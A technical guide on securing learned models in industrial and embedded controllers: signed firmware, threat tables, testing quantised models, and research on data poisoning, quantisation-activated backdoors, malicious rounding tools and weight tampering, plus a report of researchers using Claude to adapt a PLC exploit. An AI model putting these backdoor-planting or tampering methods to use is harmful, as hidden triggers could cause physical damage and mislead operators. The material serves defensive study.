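# Securing machine-learning models in industrial control and embedded devices: signed firmware, over-the-air updates and runtime assurance

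## Know the device: where learned models run and what limits them

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment, such as pumps, furnaces, railway signals or building ventilation. Engineers have traditionally programmed these computers with explicit rules, but manufacturers have begun to add learned models as well. A learned model, here usually a small neural network, gets its behaviour from numeric weights fitted to data during training. It may monitor a motor for signs of wear or set the motor's speed.

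Securing a model in an industrial controller or embedded device means ensuring that the device runs the model its maker tested and that a wrong output does not damage the plant. Most of the techniques, such as signed software, careful update procedures and backup controllers, are older than the models. The hard part is fitting them into devices that have very little memory, must meet strict deadlines and stay in service for decades.

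### Controllers and the control cycle

The 2023 guide to OT security from NIST, the US standards institute, describes the basic arrangement as a control loop. A sensor measures a physical property and sends the measurement to a controller. The controller compares it with a set point, the value the operator wants, and calculates a command. An actuator, such as a valve or a motor, carries out the command and changes the process, and the sensor measures the change. Each cycle takes from milliseconds to minutes.

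In a factory the controller is typically a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads sensors, runs control logic and sets outputs in a repeating cycle. *Combinatorial Modeling and Test Case Generation for Industrial Control Software using ACTS* (2018) describes the same loop in train-control software. Most PLCs in service work this way, according to *From AI-assisted to AI-native Industrial Control* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), although a newer standard lets events trigger the logic instead. Each pass through the loop has a fixed period, called the control cycle, and a result that arrives after the cycle has ended is a fault even if it is correct.

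A field device called a remote terminal unit (RTU) usually links equipment at a remote site to a control centre, often by radio. The control centre polls the RTU for readings at set intervals (NIST's examples are 5 and 60 seconds) and occasionally sends it a new set point. In between, the RTU can run the local process by itself.

Many smaller devices run on a microcontroller, a single chip that holds the processor, memory, inputs and outputs. *16-bit Precision of Convolutional Neural Networks on Microcontroller Units for 8-bit Costs* (2026) calls these chips the mainstream choice for industrial and internet-connected devices. The survey *Neural Network Quantization for Microcontrollers* (2025) gives typical figures of a few hundred kilobytes of memory and a clock speed between 40 and 400 MHz. *From Compression to Deployment* (2026) studies neural networks on a far smaller chip, with 16 KB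 of permanent storage, 512 bytes of working memory and no multiplication circuit, so software has to carry out the network's multiplications using simpler operations.

### An invented pump controller

To make the sizes concrete, we can use an invented controller that runs a pump to fill a water tank at a remote site. Its numbers are ordinary for its class.

| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| Processor | Microcontroller, 110 MHz |
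| Flash (permanent storage) | 512 KB |
| RAM (working memory) | 256 KB |
| Bootloader (the program that starts the device) | 32 KB |
| Firmware (the permanently stored software that makes the device work) | 140 KB |
| Model, which sets the pump speed | 100 KB |
| Control cycle | 100 ms |
| Inference (one run of the model) | 20 ms |
| Remote link | 9,600 bits per second |

The controller starts a new cycle every 100 ms by reading a pressure sensor at the bottom of the tank. The sensor produces a current that rises with the depth of the water, and the controller converts that current into a number and stores it in RAM with its other readings. The firmware passes the readings to the model, which takes 20 ms to calculate a pump speed. The firmware then writes that speed to the motor drive, which speeds up or slows down the pump. Every other job, including any security check that has to happen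 while the pump is running, must fit into the remaining 80 ms.

Storage is tight too. The bootloader, firmware and model take 272 KB of flash, which leaves 240 KB, exactly enough for a second copy of the firmware and model. The link runs at 9,600 bits per second, so sending the model alone takes about 85 seconds if the link carries no other traffic and loses no data.

Water is a realistic setting for the example. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports an industry coalition's warning about recent cyberattacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. Many of the affected devices should never have been on the internet, and many had default passwords or none. These are old failings unrelated to learned models, and a site that has not fixed them gains little from protecting its model file.

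### Where models sit in a plant

Plant engineers commonly describe their networks with the Purdue Model, a hierarchy that runs from the physical process up to the corporate office. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) uses this hierarchy to sort AI applications. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote the guidance with partner agencies in the US and six other countries.

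| Purdue level | What sits there | AI uses in the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Supplying data to train models or to spot significant deviations |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs and RTUs | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing and keeping a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Control-room systems and operator screens | Early signs of equipment trouble, with alerts to operators |
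| 3: site-wide supervision | Production management and databases of past readings | Predicting maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Corporate IT | Improving workflows, including with language models and agents; analysing OT and IT data together, for instance to find threats |

According to the guidance, predictive models typically run at Levels 0 to 3 and large language models at Levels 4 and 5. The table includes both established and potential uses, so it doesn't show how common any of them is.

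The pump controller belongs at Level 1, but its model does more than the Level 1 row describes. The uses in that row are mostly classification, such as deciding whether a vibration is normal or a state is safe, while the pump model sets the motor's speed.

That difference matters more for safety than the level does. An advisory model sends its output to a person, a log or an alarm. If it is wrong, an operator may notice before anything moves, though false alarms still distract operators and may lead to needless shutdowns. When a model sets an output, no person checks it before it reaches the actuator.

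Liu and colleagues find that AI in industrial control acts mainly as decision support, but they also recognise "AI-in-the-loop", where a model such as a visual inspection system sits inside the control logic. Some models control equipment directly, at least in research. *End-to-End Low-Level Neural Control of an Industrial-Grade 6D Magnetic Levitation System* (2025) describes a neural network that controls a levitation system within a cycle of 250 microseconds, 400 times shorter than the pump's. A single late cycle counts as a hard fault in this system. The developers had to write their own code for the network, and tuning it to the processor's vector instructions made it eight times faster than a plain version.

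A fusion experiment shows how a model can move from advice to control in steps. *Real-time virtual circuits for plasma shape control via neural network emulators* (2026) describes how researchers at MAST Upgrade, a British fusion machine, first ran their networks in "piggyback" mode. The conventional controller drove the plasma while the new system recorded the coil requests it would have made from the same measurements. The networks took part in active control only afterwards, when they supplied selected entries of a matrix that the ordinary controller used. The machine's protection system stayed as it was. The pump's owner could similarly let the old controller set the speed for a season while logging the model's suggestions. This takes time, though the model cannot cause an overflow during the trial. But the trial cannot show how the tank would have behaved under the model's commands,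 because the model never issued any.

The joint guidance recommends that owners limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. NSA (2025), one of its co-authors, summarises this as keeping a human in the loop for critical decisions. A person can't approve ten pump speeds a second, so human oversight of a device like this one has to mean setting the limits in advance and being able to take over.

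### From a trained network to an 8-bit model file

Developers train a network on an ordinary computer or a server, which usually stores each weight as a 32-bit floating-point number. The pump's model has roughly 100,000 weights. At four bytes each, they would take about 400 KB, bringing the total with the bootloader and firmware to 572 KB, more than the chip's flash can hold. Developers therefore quantise the model, which means storing the numbers with fewer bits, commonly as 8-bit integers. At one byte per weight, the file takes about 100 KB. Integer arithmetic also suits these processors, many of which handle floating-point numbers slowly or only in software.

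The usual method picks a step size *s* and an offset *z* for each group of numbers, and replaces a value *x* by

q = round(x / s) + z,

where q must lie between −128 and 127. To recover an approximate value, the software computes s × (q − z). Suppose the weights in one layer run from −1.27 to 1.27. A step of 0.01 and an offset of zero cover that range. The weight 0.834 becomes the integer 83, which stands for 0.83, so the error is 0.004. Within the range no error exceeds half a step. A value outside it gets the nearest end: 1.60 becomes 127, which stands for 1.27, and this error is much larger.

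Weights are fixed after training, so their range is known. The range of the activations, the values that pass between layers, depends on the sensor readings, so developers have to estimate it by running sample data through the network. *Edge AI and TinyML for Resource-Constrained Agriculture* (2026) warns that calibrating on narrowly controlled data may preserve benchmark accuracy while performance in the field gets worse. Based on the formula, this could happen to the pump if all the samples come from a dry summer. A storm may then push the activations past the end of the range, leaving the model unable to distinguish a large inflow from a very large one.

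Developers can quantise after training, which changes little in their process, or simulate the coarse arithmetic during training, which generally preserves more accuracy in sensitive models. They can also use a precision other than eight bits. *16-bit Precision of Convolutional Neural Networks on Microcontroller Units for 8-bit Costs* presents a 16-bit method whose computation, running time and energy use are comparable to 8-bit quantisation. For the pump, plain two-byte weights would still double the file to about 200 KB.

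The result is a model file that the device loads, containing the weights, the step sizes and offsets, and a description of the layers. It sits in flash next to the firmware, which contains the code that does the multiplying and adding, while RAM holds the activations. *Deep Microcompression* (2026) describes a network on a very small chip, with 16,384 bytes of weights and 10,578 bytes of code in 32 KB of flash, and 1,296 bytes of working memory. One inference took 2.8 seconds. The network fits the chip but is far too slow for a 100 ms cycle, so a developer has to check size and speed separately. *From Tiny Machine Learning to Tiny Deep Learning* (2025) mentions limits such as 64 KB of RAM and 10 ms per inference. The pump's 20 ms is 2.2 million clock ticks, or about 22 per weight if the network uses each weight once. The worst-case execution time, an upper bound that holds on every cycle,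 is harder to establish than a typical time.

### Hashes, authentication codes and signatures

Because the model is a separate file, someone can replace it and leave the firmware untouched. Three cryptographic tools help a device to notice.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common one, produces 32 bytes, and changing a single weight in the model changes about half of those bits. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same SHA-256 hash. On its own, a hash stored next to the model protects only against accidental changes, because an attacker who can replace the model can also replace the hash.

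A message authentication code adds a secret key that sender and receiver share. The sender computes a short code from the message and the key, and the receiver repeats the calculation and compares the results. The calculation is fast, which suits short messages on a slow link. But any device that can check a code can also produce one. If every pump controller of a given model holds the same key, a thief who extracts it from one can forge messages to all of them.

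A digital signature uses two keys. The manufacturer signs with a private key that never leaves its premises, and each device checks the signature with a public key that cannot create one. An attacker who takes a controller apart therefore finds no key that can sign files. Signature calculations are much slower than those for an authentication code, so the signer normally signs a file's hash rather than the whole file. A valid signature shows who signed the file and that it has not changed since, but not that the model in it is good.

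### Why office IT practice transfers badly

Office computers already use all of these tools, along with virus scanners, monthly patches and automatic restarts. Installing the same package in a plant often fails, and NIST explains why in its comparison of office and industrial systems. The 2023 text remains the final version. A draft successor, NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), adds material on water and wastewater systems, and its comment period ran until 30 November 2026.

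Memory is the first obstacle. OT equipment has the resources for its industrial job and may have none left for added security functions. The pump controller's 240 KB of free flash is far too small for a typical office security suite. Processor time is just as scarce. A background scan that occupies the processor for 200 ms would go unnoticed on a laptop, but the pump controller would lose two whole control cycles to it.

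Patching is also harder in a plant than in an office, where staff can install an update and restart the machine overnight. In a plant, the supplier and the owner both need to test the change first, the owner has to plan the outage days or weeks ahead, and the system may need revalidation afterwards. Sometimes only one supplier can service the equipment, and adding another company's security product without that supplier's agreement can end the support. If a device at a remote pump fails to restart after an update, a technician may have to drive for hours to reach it.

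NIST estimates that office components last three to five years and OT components 10 to 15, sometimes longer. McNamara (2026), in *New Software. Old Hardware. Emerging Problems*, reports modern software running inside systems that went into service 30 years ago. An update mechanism designed today for the pump controller may therefore still be in use decades from now, when a new generation of engineers will have to maintain it and attackers will have much better computers.

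OT also has different priorities from office security, which tends to start with keeping data secret. According to NIST, OT typically puts safety first, then integrity and availability, then confidentiality. NIST considers security measures that impair safety unacceptable. Locking an account after five wrong passwords is sensible in an office, but on an operator's screen it could keep someone from stopping a pump while the tank overflows. A false or missing water-level reading also matters far more than a leaked one. When a device lacks the resources for every protection, these priorities favour signatures and authentication codes over encryption.

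Secrecy still matters to some degree. CISA notes that pressures, flow rates and similar readings can reveal what an organisation is doing, and that a model trained on them may preserve that information in statistical form for much longer than the readings themselves would last. For example, the pump's 100 KB file could hold traces of when a town uses its water.

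## List the ways a deployed model can be changed, stolen or misled

An attacker who copies the pump's model may learn something about the town, but the pump keeps working. An attacker who changes the model, or the readings it receives, can make the tank overflow. These attacks require different access, and a measure that stops one may not stop the other, so an engineer needs a list of threats before choosing protections.

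### A threat table for the pump controller

The table's rows follow the model's path from the maker's computers to the motor. The debug port in the third and last rows is the connector that engineers use to program a chip and inspect its memory.

| Threat | Access the attacker needs | Effect on the plant | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering before release | The maker's training data, build computers or signing process | Every pump receives a bad model with a valid signature; it may behave normally until certain readings occur | Controls on data and build computers; tests on the exact file for release; a second person to approve signing |
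| Replacement in transit | The radio link, the update server or a technician's laptop | The controller installs a different model, or an old one with a known fault | A signature check before installation; a stored version number that blocks older releases |
| Overwriting in storage | A maintenance password, or the debug port | Wrong pump speeds that continue after a restart | A locked debug port; write protection; a signature check at every start-up |
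| Corruption in memory | Code running on the controller, or equipment that disturbs the chip | Wrong speeds for one cycle or until the next restart | Error-correcting memory; repeated checks while the pump runs |
| False input data | The sensor, its wiring or any network that carries readings | A sound model sees a low tank and keeps filling it | Authenticated messages; a second sensor; a separate high-level switch that stops the pump |
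| Altered output commands | The connection to the motor drive, or the control-centre link | The motor runs at the attacker's speed, whatever the model calculates | Authenticated commands; speed limits in the drive; the same high-level switch |
| Copying of the model | One device with an open debug port, or an update file | No immediate effect; the copy may reveal water use and help in planning another attack | Read protection on the chip; encrypted updates if the device can afford them |

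Signatures mainly help against the threats in the second and third rows. If someone corrupts the training data (poisoning), the maker will sign the resulting model like any other. False readings and altered commands can make a tank overflow without changing the model file, so its signature stays valid. Memory corruption can happen without an attacker, since electrical noise can flip a bit, but a person with the right equipment can also cause such errors deliberately (fault injection).

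A signature has to cover the constants that convert the model's inputs and outputs, as well as its weights. The controller uses a stored step size to convert the model's 8-bit output into a speed. Doubling the step size doubles the resulting speeds, up to the drive's maximum, without changing the weights. An attacker can also mislead the model by changing the constants that convert the sensor's current into a water depth, if these are kept in a separate, unsigned settings file.

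Attacks on phone apps show that this is practical. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) describes one that targets the code that prepares images for a model. It succeeded against about 82% of 320 apps and required no knowledge of the models.

### What researchers have studied, and what they have neglected

Research on attacks against TinyML models, which run on microcontrollers and similar chips, is recent. *TinyML Security* (Huckelberry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) counted about 347 publications on TinyML models, hardware and software from 2015 to 2023, but only nine on TinyML security. Many of those nine used small models to protect something else.

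The survey used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard severity scale that runs up to 10, to rate eleven attacks. Attacks on model updates and interception of network traffic scored highest, at 7.5 each. Overwriting a device's memory scored 6.1. Copying the model and misleading it with crafted inputs each scored 4.2. Much of the difference arises because an attacker can reach an update through a nearby network, while the survey assumed that most of the other attacks required physical contact with the device.

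Those scores are a poor guide to priorities for the pump. A false reading may arrive by radio, without physical contact, and the scale rates harm to a device rather than the damage from a flood. The plant's owner would do better to start with the effects in the table's third column and ask which ones the site could tolerate.

The survey is more useful on which defenses are practical for a small chip. Suitable microcontrollers already offered secure boot, in which each stage of start-up verifies the next before running it. They also offered settings that block reading or writing of flash, and memory that corrects one wrong bit and detects two. Protection against power analysis takes much more computing time or memory. In that attack, someone measures the chip's power use to work out its secrets, including a model's weights. One common countermeasure for encryption either doubles the computing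 time or needs over 64 KB of memory, a quarter of the pump controller's RAM. The attacker also needs physical access to the device, so a pump owner could reasonably leave this threat until later.

Many small chips had no trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that hardware isolates from ordinary software, so Huckelberry and colleagues left out attacks on these environments. That has begun to change, and the 2026 review includes a 2023 system that protects a quantised network with TrustZone-M, Arm's isolation hardware for microcontrollers.

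Tsiatsikas and colleagues give the total for their review as 71 works published between 2019 and 2025. Their selection table contains 61, and the ten earlier surveys that they discuss separately probably make up the rest. Of the 61, 17 present attacks and 44 present defences. The two groups concentrate on different problems:

| What the attack does | Attack papers | Defence papers |
|---|---|---|
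| Misleads the model with crafted inputs | 6 | 0 |
| Copies the model | 4 | 27 |
| Extracts private data | 2 | 10 |
| Exploits the hardware | 2 | 3 |
| Tampers with the model or its processing | 2 | 3 |
| Slows the device or drains its battery | 1 | 0 |

(The defence figures come from the review's discussion and add up to 43, one short of its total.)

The first row shows a gap in work on adversarial inputs, which are inputs that someone has altered, often very slightly, to make a model give a wrong answer. About a third of the attack papers deal with them, but no defence paper does. The search may explain part of this gap. It required papers to mention a term such as "on-device inference" or "TinyML", so it would have missed existing general work on making models more robust. The finding therefore applies only to defences built and evaluated for small devices.

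For industrial equipment, the second row is at least as worrying. Most of the defence papers keep the model secret, while three protect it from tampering, but a plant needs protection from tampering more than secrecy. Only two of the defence papers deal with TinyML, though both address tampering. Many of the others target phones, which have far more memory and often a protected region large enough to hold part of a network.

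Keeping a model secret makes it somewhat safer, because a copied model is easier to mislead. One group in the review converted 92.6% of the 244 phone models it tried back into an editable form. Attacks that used the models' internals then worked 89% of the time, compared with 10% for attacks that didn't. Someone with a copy of the pump's model could likewise search at leisure for readings that make the pump run at full speed. But the pump's model uses few readings, and an attacker who can falsify the water level can overflow the tank without such a search. Secrecy matters more for a model that reads camera images or vibration patterns, where a harmful change can be too small for a person or a simple range check to detect.

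### Sixteen bytes in an Apple model

An attacker may need to change only a few bytes of a model to alter its predictions. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) collected 1,137 model files from Apple's operating systems and found that 368 exposed unencrypted weights. They then edited two models in place on a test device. In one, which predicts how a person will interact with the device, overwriting 16 bytes of the weight file changed the answer for seven of eight test inputs and produced a tie on the eighth. In the other, which predicts whether someone will use a widget, reversing the signs of the values in 64 bytes changed every test prediction.

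The researchers inspected the code and found nothing that checked the weights when the system loaded them. They argue that hashing each file at loading would have caught all their edits with little overhead.

The edits required extensive access. The researchers used a virtual iPhone that they had jailbroken, or freed from Apple's restrictions, and had full administrator rights on it. Apple keeps these models on a sealed, read-only part of storage that the phone verifies at start-up, so an attacker with administrator rights on an ordinary iPhone could read the files but not alter them there. Restarting the test device restored the original predictions, although the researchers think that someone who controlled the start-up process could make a change survive a restart. They tested the models directly and did not observe an Apple feature acting on a false prediction.

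The researchers replaced four weights, or 16 bytes, which was about 8% of a weight file only 208 bytes long. The same share of the pump's model would be nearly 8 KB. The size of a change is a weak guide to its effect, though, since the step-size example requires changing just one number. A cryptographic hash detects either change.

On industrial devices, too, a check at start-up verifies only what the device held at that moment, so a later change can go unnoticed. This matters more for the pump than for a phone, because a controller may run for months between restarts. Checking the weights when they are loaded may not help much either, because the pump's firmware can read them straight from flash in every cycle, with no separate loading step after start-up. The controller therefore has to schedule repeated checks and fit them into the 80 ms that inference leaves free.

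The difficulty of gaining access is less comparable between phones and industrial controllers. Jailbreaking a current phone takes specialist work, while some industrial controllers still accept a default password. But a password that lets someone edit the control program may not give access to the flash memory that holds the model. Access varies by product, so an assessor should ask the manufacturer which connections can write to the model's storage area and what each one requires.

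### Who is attacking controllers now

Attackers are already changing what controllers do. In July 2026, they targeted more than 100 internet-exposed US water systems, according to a CISA count (eSecurity Planet, *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month*). More than 30 were in Minnesota, where a coordinated attack took place on 26 and 27 July (Vicens, 2026, *Minnesota IT officials disclose ‘coordinated cyberattack’*). CISA (2026) warned at the end of the month that in some cases attackers had changed passwords to lock operators out of their equipment.

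The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) reports effects similar to those in the threat table, including loss of pressure and flooding. At least one organisation noticed unexpected differences in the control logic at several sites, then found altered project files, from which engineers load a controller's program. The FBI also notes that outside contractors often set up many customers' networks in similar ways, so a method that works at one site may work at others. A maker that ships the same pump controller with the same password to 50 towns creates the same problem.

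The false-data row also has a partial precedent. Cybersecurity Help's *FBI warns of Iranian cyberattacks on PLCs* reports that attackers whom US agencies link to Iran have manipulated the data on operators' screens, although the false values misled people rather than a model. The firmware attack on Polish wind and solar farms is a warning about the storage row.

In *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (August 2026), NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warned that attackers are using AI-generated scripts disguised as legitimate monitoring software. The scripts can read and write a controller's memory, its configuration and its ladder logic, the diagram-like program that many PLCs run. The targets include both Siemens' ordinary controllers and its safety controllers. The agencies judge that the attackers are probably still exploring their targets and refining their methods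 to prepare for later disruption.

Attackers get in by a familiar route, through controllers exposed to the internet with old software or default passwords. The agencies advise owners to take PLCs off the internet, install security patches, restrict which computers can program the controllers, and watch for changes outside planned maintenance. They also advise comparing each controller's firmware version with a trusted backup copy. For the pump, it would make sense to keep a trusted hash of the model with that backup.

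A more demanding attack exploits a flaw in the controller's software to run the attacker's code on it. The security company Forescout tested whether AI could help with this. Its researchers used Anthropic's Claude models to adapt a working attack on one WAGO PLC to a similar PLC. They gave the models the original attack, the second controller's firmware and a physical device to test on.

The attack worked, but the researchers repeatedly had to correct Claude's false leads and supply details of the firmware. The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes of session time over several days and cost $535.74 in usage fees. That figure excludes the earlier stages and the researchers' pay. Once harmless test code ran on the controller, Claude produced two more working versions in 12 minutes. The researchers then tried to extend the attack into a tool for controlling the device remotely, and one attempt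 wrote to permanent storage and disabled the PLC for good.

Forescout sells protection for this kind of equipment, so it stands to gain if the threat is taken seriously, but it concedes that the same researcher might have finished sooner and more cheaply without AI. The cost figure will soon be out of date, because the team used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which stronger models have already replaced.

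The experiment affects the choice of defences in two ways. Code running inside the pump controller could alter the model in memory, skip the firmware's checks and send any speed to the motor. The high-level switch therefore has to cut the pump's power through wiring that doesn't depend on the controller. A failed attack can also destroy a controller, so the site needs a spare and a way to run the pump by hand.

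It is unclear whether anyone has attacked a learned model in a working plant. The Siemens advisory describes interference with controller memory and ordinary control logic, and does not mention learned models. An attacker who can already rewrite the control logic has little reason to change the model's weights. But an attack on the model could also be hard to recognise. An operator who found the pump running at strange speeds might well blame poor training, and without a trusted hash to compare the model against, nobody could tell whether it had been tampered with.

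## Test and freeze the exact model the device will run

Pump controllers will accept any model with a valid signature, even one that overflows the tank. The maker therefore has to test the model before signing it, and has to include the converted 8-bit file in those tests because the device never runs the original.

Conversion to 8 bits usually reduces accuracy only slightly. Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks*, converted nine clean image classifiers with TensorFlow Lite, Google's toolkit for small devices, and accuracy changed by at most 0.06 percentage points. Coarser formats are less predictable, and a good result on one task is weak evidence about another. Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, simulated 4-bit weights in two networks of the same design. Accuracy fell from 96.0% to 95.6% in the network that recognised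 traffic signs, and from 90.8% to 52.7% in the one that sorted small photographs into ten categories.

### From training data to a recorded hash

For the pump's model, the procedure could run as follows:

1. Fix the inputs. Store and hash the training data, the calibration data and a held-out set of readings that training never used. Record the exact version of every tool.
2. Convert the model on two computers that obtained the tools separately, and compare the hashes of the two files. A difference may mean that one copy of a tool is faulty, or only that the conversion involves random choices, which the maker then has to fix as well.
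3. Run the original and the converted model on the held-out set and compare their outputs.
4. Run the converted file on the real microcontroller with the release firmware. Its outputs should match an exact integer simulation on a desktop computer, and any mismatch points to different rounding or a bug in the device's code. At 20 ms each, 10,000 readings take 200 seconds.
5. Check the results against acceptance limits that someone wrote down before the test.
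6. Hash the file that passed, store the hash with the results, and send only that file for signing.

Any later change to the file, however small, sends the maker back to step 3 at least.

The joint guidance from CISA and its partners recommends a similar progression from test infrastructure, where rough tests are quick to repeat, to realistic systems outside production, including hardware in the loop. For the pump, the real controller is connected to a computer that simulates the tank. The computer supplies the sensor current, reads the speed command and calculates the new water level. This can reveal errors that a comparison of single outputs misses, because each speed command affects the next sensor reading.

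### A worked comparison

Suppose the pump at full speed raises the water by 30 mm a minute, and flow is proportional to speed. If the model always runs the pump 2 percentage points too fast, the level rises by an extra 0.6 mm a minute, or 36 mm an hour. At that rate, the extra water would take about eight hours to fill the 300 mm between the normal maximum and the high-level switch. The maker decides this is slow enough for an operator to notice, and sets a limit of 2 points for any single reading and 0.5 points for the average.

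| Held-out reading | Original model, % of full speed | Converted model, % of full speed | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter full | 87.3 | 87.2 | 0.1 |
| Half full | 61.9 | 62.0 | 0.1 |
| Three-quarters full | 33.4 | 33.6 | 0.2 |
| Nearly full, dry weather | 12.7 | 12.4 | 0.3 |
| Nearly full, storm inflow | 4.1 | 9.6 | 5.5 |

The converted model's output moves in steps of 0.4 points, so rounding it accounts for up to 0.2 points of error. The storm reading fails in the dangerous direction, because the pump runs at more than twice the intended speed when the tank is nearly full. The likely cause is a calibration set without storms, which made the activation range too narrow.

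An average could hide this. If 20 of 10,000 held-out readings came from storms, their errors would add only 0.011 points to the average, and the file would pass. The maker therefore also needs the limit on single readings, and enough rare cases in the held-out set to test it. After adding storm readings to the calibration data, the maker converts the model again and repeats every test, including those the earlier version passed.

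This comparison shows only that the converted model matches the original. If the original learned the wrong speeds, the converted model will reproduce them, so the maker also has to check the original against speeds that engineers consider correct.

### Poisoned training data

A model can learn wrong behaviour from bad training data, whether the data is bad by accident or because someone poisoned it. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, measured how much damage a small amount of bad data does. They used recordings of normal operation and staged attacks at Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a research plant. They trained eleven anomaly detectors on supposedly normal data that included some of the attack recordings.

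The researchers scored each detector by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are genuine with the share of attacks detected, and has a maximum of 1. The best detector on clean data, a neural network that reads sequences of measurements, fell from 0.881 to about 0.440 when they added attack samples equal to 1% of the training data. Three detectors that compare each reading with its nearest neighbours did even worse. Two simpler methods, principal component analysis and a support vector machine, started at about 0.81 and never lost more than 0.07, even with 10% added. Random noise in the normal records did little harm at the one strength they tested.

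The attacker in this experiment knew which measurements the detector used and could change the training data, but could not change the data used to set alarm thresholds or the final test data. Many real cases are harder to defend. If all three datasets come from one faulty export of the plant's database, the bad records will also distort the thresholds and the test. The results come from a single plant, and the researchers did not tune every detector equally, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere.

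This kind of failure can happen without an attacker. An engineer who misaligns the timestamps of an incident may label part of it as normal. For the pump, the maker should ask someone who knows the site to review the training records, and should take the held-out set from a separate period and, ideally, a separate logger.

### Backdoors that appear after conversion

A backdoor is a form of poisoning that accuracy tests miss. The attacker trains the model to behave normally except when a chosen pattern, called the trigger, appears in its input. In image experiments, the trigger is often a small white square. For the pump, it might be an unusual sequence of readings that makes the model output a full-speed command.

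Some backdoors have no effect until someone quantises the model. They work because many different weights round to the same integer. With a step of 0.01, for example, every weight between 0.825 and 0.835 becomes 83. An attacker can first train a full-precision model with a backdoor, then retrain it to remove the backdoor while keeping each weight within the range that rounds to the same integer. The retrained model ignores the trigger, but quantising it produces the same integers as quantising the original backdoored model, so the backdoor returns.

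Ma and colleagues did this with three network designs and three image datasets. Before conversion, the trigger worked on about 1% of images or fewer, a rate that ordinary mistakes would explain. After standard 8-bit conversion in TensorFlow Lite, it worked on 98.8% to 100% of images, and accuracy on images without the trigger stayed close to that of a clean model. Google's TensorFlow Lite team confirmed that adjusting the tool could not prevent the attack, because the attack relies on the rounding itself.

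A similar attack from the same year, described in *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021), was less well hidden. On one dataset, the trigger already worked on 9% to 29% of images before conversion, and on 96% to 100% after conversion to 4 bits. In a replication in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026), the success rate exceeded 90% at 8 bits. All these attacks require the attacker to control the training of the model that the victim converts, so a maker who trains the pump's model in-house is much less exposed than one who downloads a model or pays a contractor for it.

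The comparison in step 3 would not find such a backdoor, because the held-out set doesn't contain the trigger. Specialised detectors exist, but published advice conflicts on whether to run them before or after conversion. Pandey and Ye recommend scanning before conversion. They tested five detectors on two models with ordinary backdoors. Only Neural Cleanse worked at full precision, and none worked after 8-bit conversion. Ma and colleagues recommend examining the converted model, because in their models there was nothing to detect before conversion. Neural Cleanse detected the backdoor in four of their nine converted models.

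Converting the integers back into ordinary numbers may help with both problems. Neural Cleanse searches for a small change to the input that pushes every image into one category, and this search needs smooth arithmetic. It gave every category the same score on Pandey and Ye's 8-bit models, which suggests that the search had failed. It worked on one of their two 4-bit models, which stored rounded weights but calculated in floating point. A maker could compute s × (q − z) for every weight in the release file and scan the result. That copy contains the rounding that activates the backdoor, but a clean scan would still be weak evidence.

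### Removing a backdoor nobody has found

A maker can also try to disrupt a possible backdoor without detecting it. In *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026) compared four ways of doing this, including their own method, QVec. Before the final conversion, QVec moves each weight slightly in the direction opposite to its rounding error. For example, a weight of 0.834 rounds down by 0.004 to 0.83, which is stored as the integer 83. Adding half of that error gives 0.836, which is stored as 84. Weights near the middle of a rounding interval keep their integers, but enough of the others change to disrupt the pattern the attacker set up.

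These are their results for MobileNetV2, a small image network, at 8 bits. The percentages are how often the trigger still worked in each of two published attacks. The first attack comes from work on language models, and the second is from *Qu-ANTI-zation*.

| Defence | What it does | First attack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary conversion | 97.3% | 96.7% |
| Noise | Adds small random numbers to the weights | 5.8% | 34.6% |
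| EFRAP | Changes which way weights round | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| LAC | Corrects shifts in the activations | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| QVec | Moves weights against their rounding error | 0.2% | 5.2% |

Ma and colleagues recommended noise, the easiest of the four methods to apply, but against the second attack it also cut accuracy from 86% to 66%. The other three methods kept accuracy above 88%.

These figures are probably optimistic. Among the settings that preserve accuracy, QVec's published procedure picks the one with the lowest attack success, which a maker can't measure without knowing the trigger. *ReQOR* (2026), a defence for language models, is stricter and requires the defender to choose all settings without seeing whether the attack succeeds. Every defence also changes the model, so the maker has to apply it before the acceptance tests.

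None of this helps if the conversion tool is malicious. In *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an attacker who changes only the tool's rounding code plants a backdoor in a clean model. The altered code chooses whether each weight rounds up or down, using the small calibration set that the user supplies. At 4 bits the trigger usually worked on more than 90% of images. Rounding leaves less room at 8 bits, and the results varied widely:

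| Network and dataset (8-bit) | Trigger success | Accuracy, normal tool | Accuracy, altered tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 35.1% | 92.1% | 88.9% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 95.3% | 53.4% | 20.5% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 83.6% | 65.4% | 65.0% |
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 99.2% | 97.5% | 97.2% |

An ordinary accuracy test would expose the second attack and perhaps the first, but it could easily miss the last two. The double conversion in step 2 gives better protection, unless the attacker has altered both copies of the tool. If the tool is supposed to round to the nearest integer, the maker can also write a short program that recalculates all 100,000 weights and compares them with the file. This check suits only a simple converter, because some legitimate tools round in other directions to preserve accuracy. It also can't detect Ma and colleagues' attack, in which the weights are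 rounded correctly.

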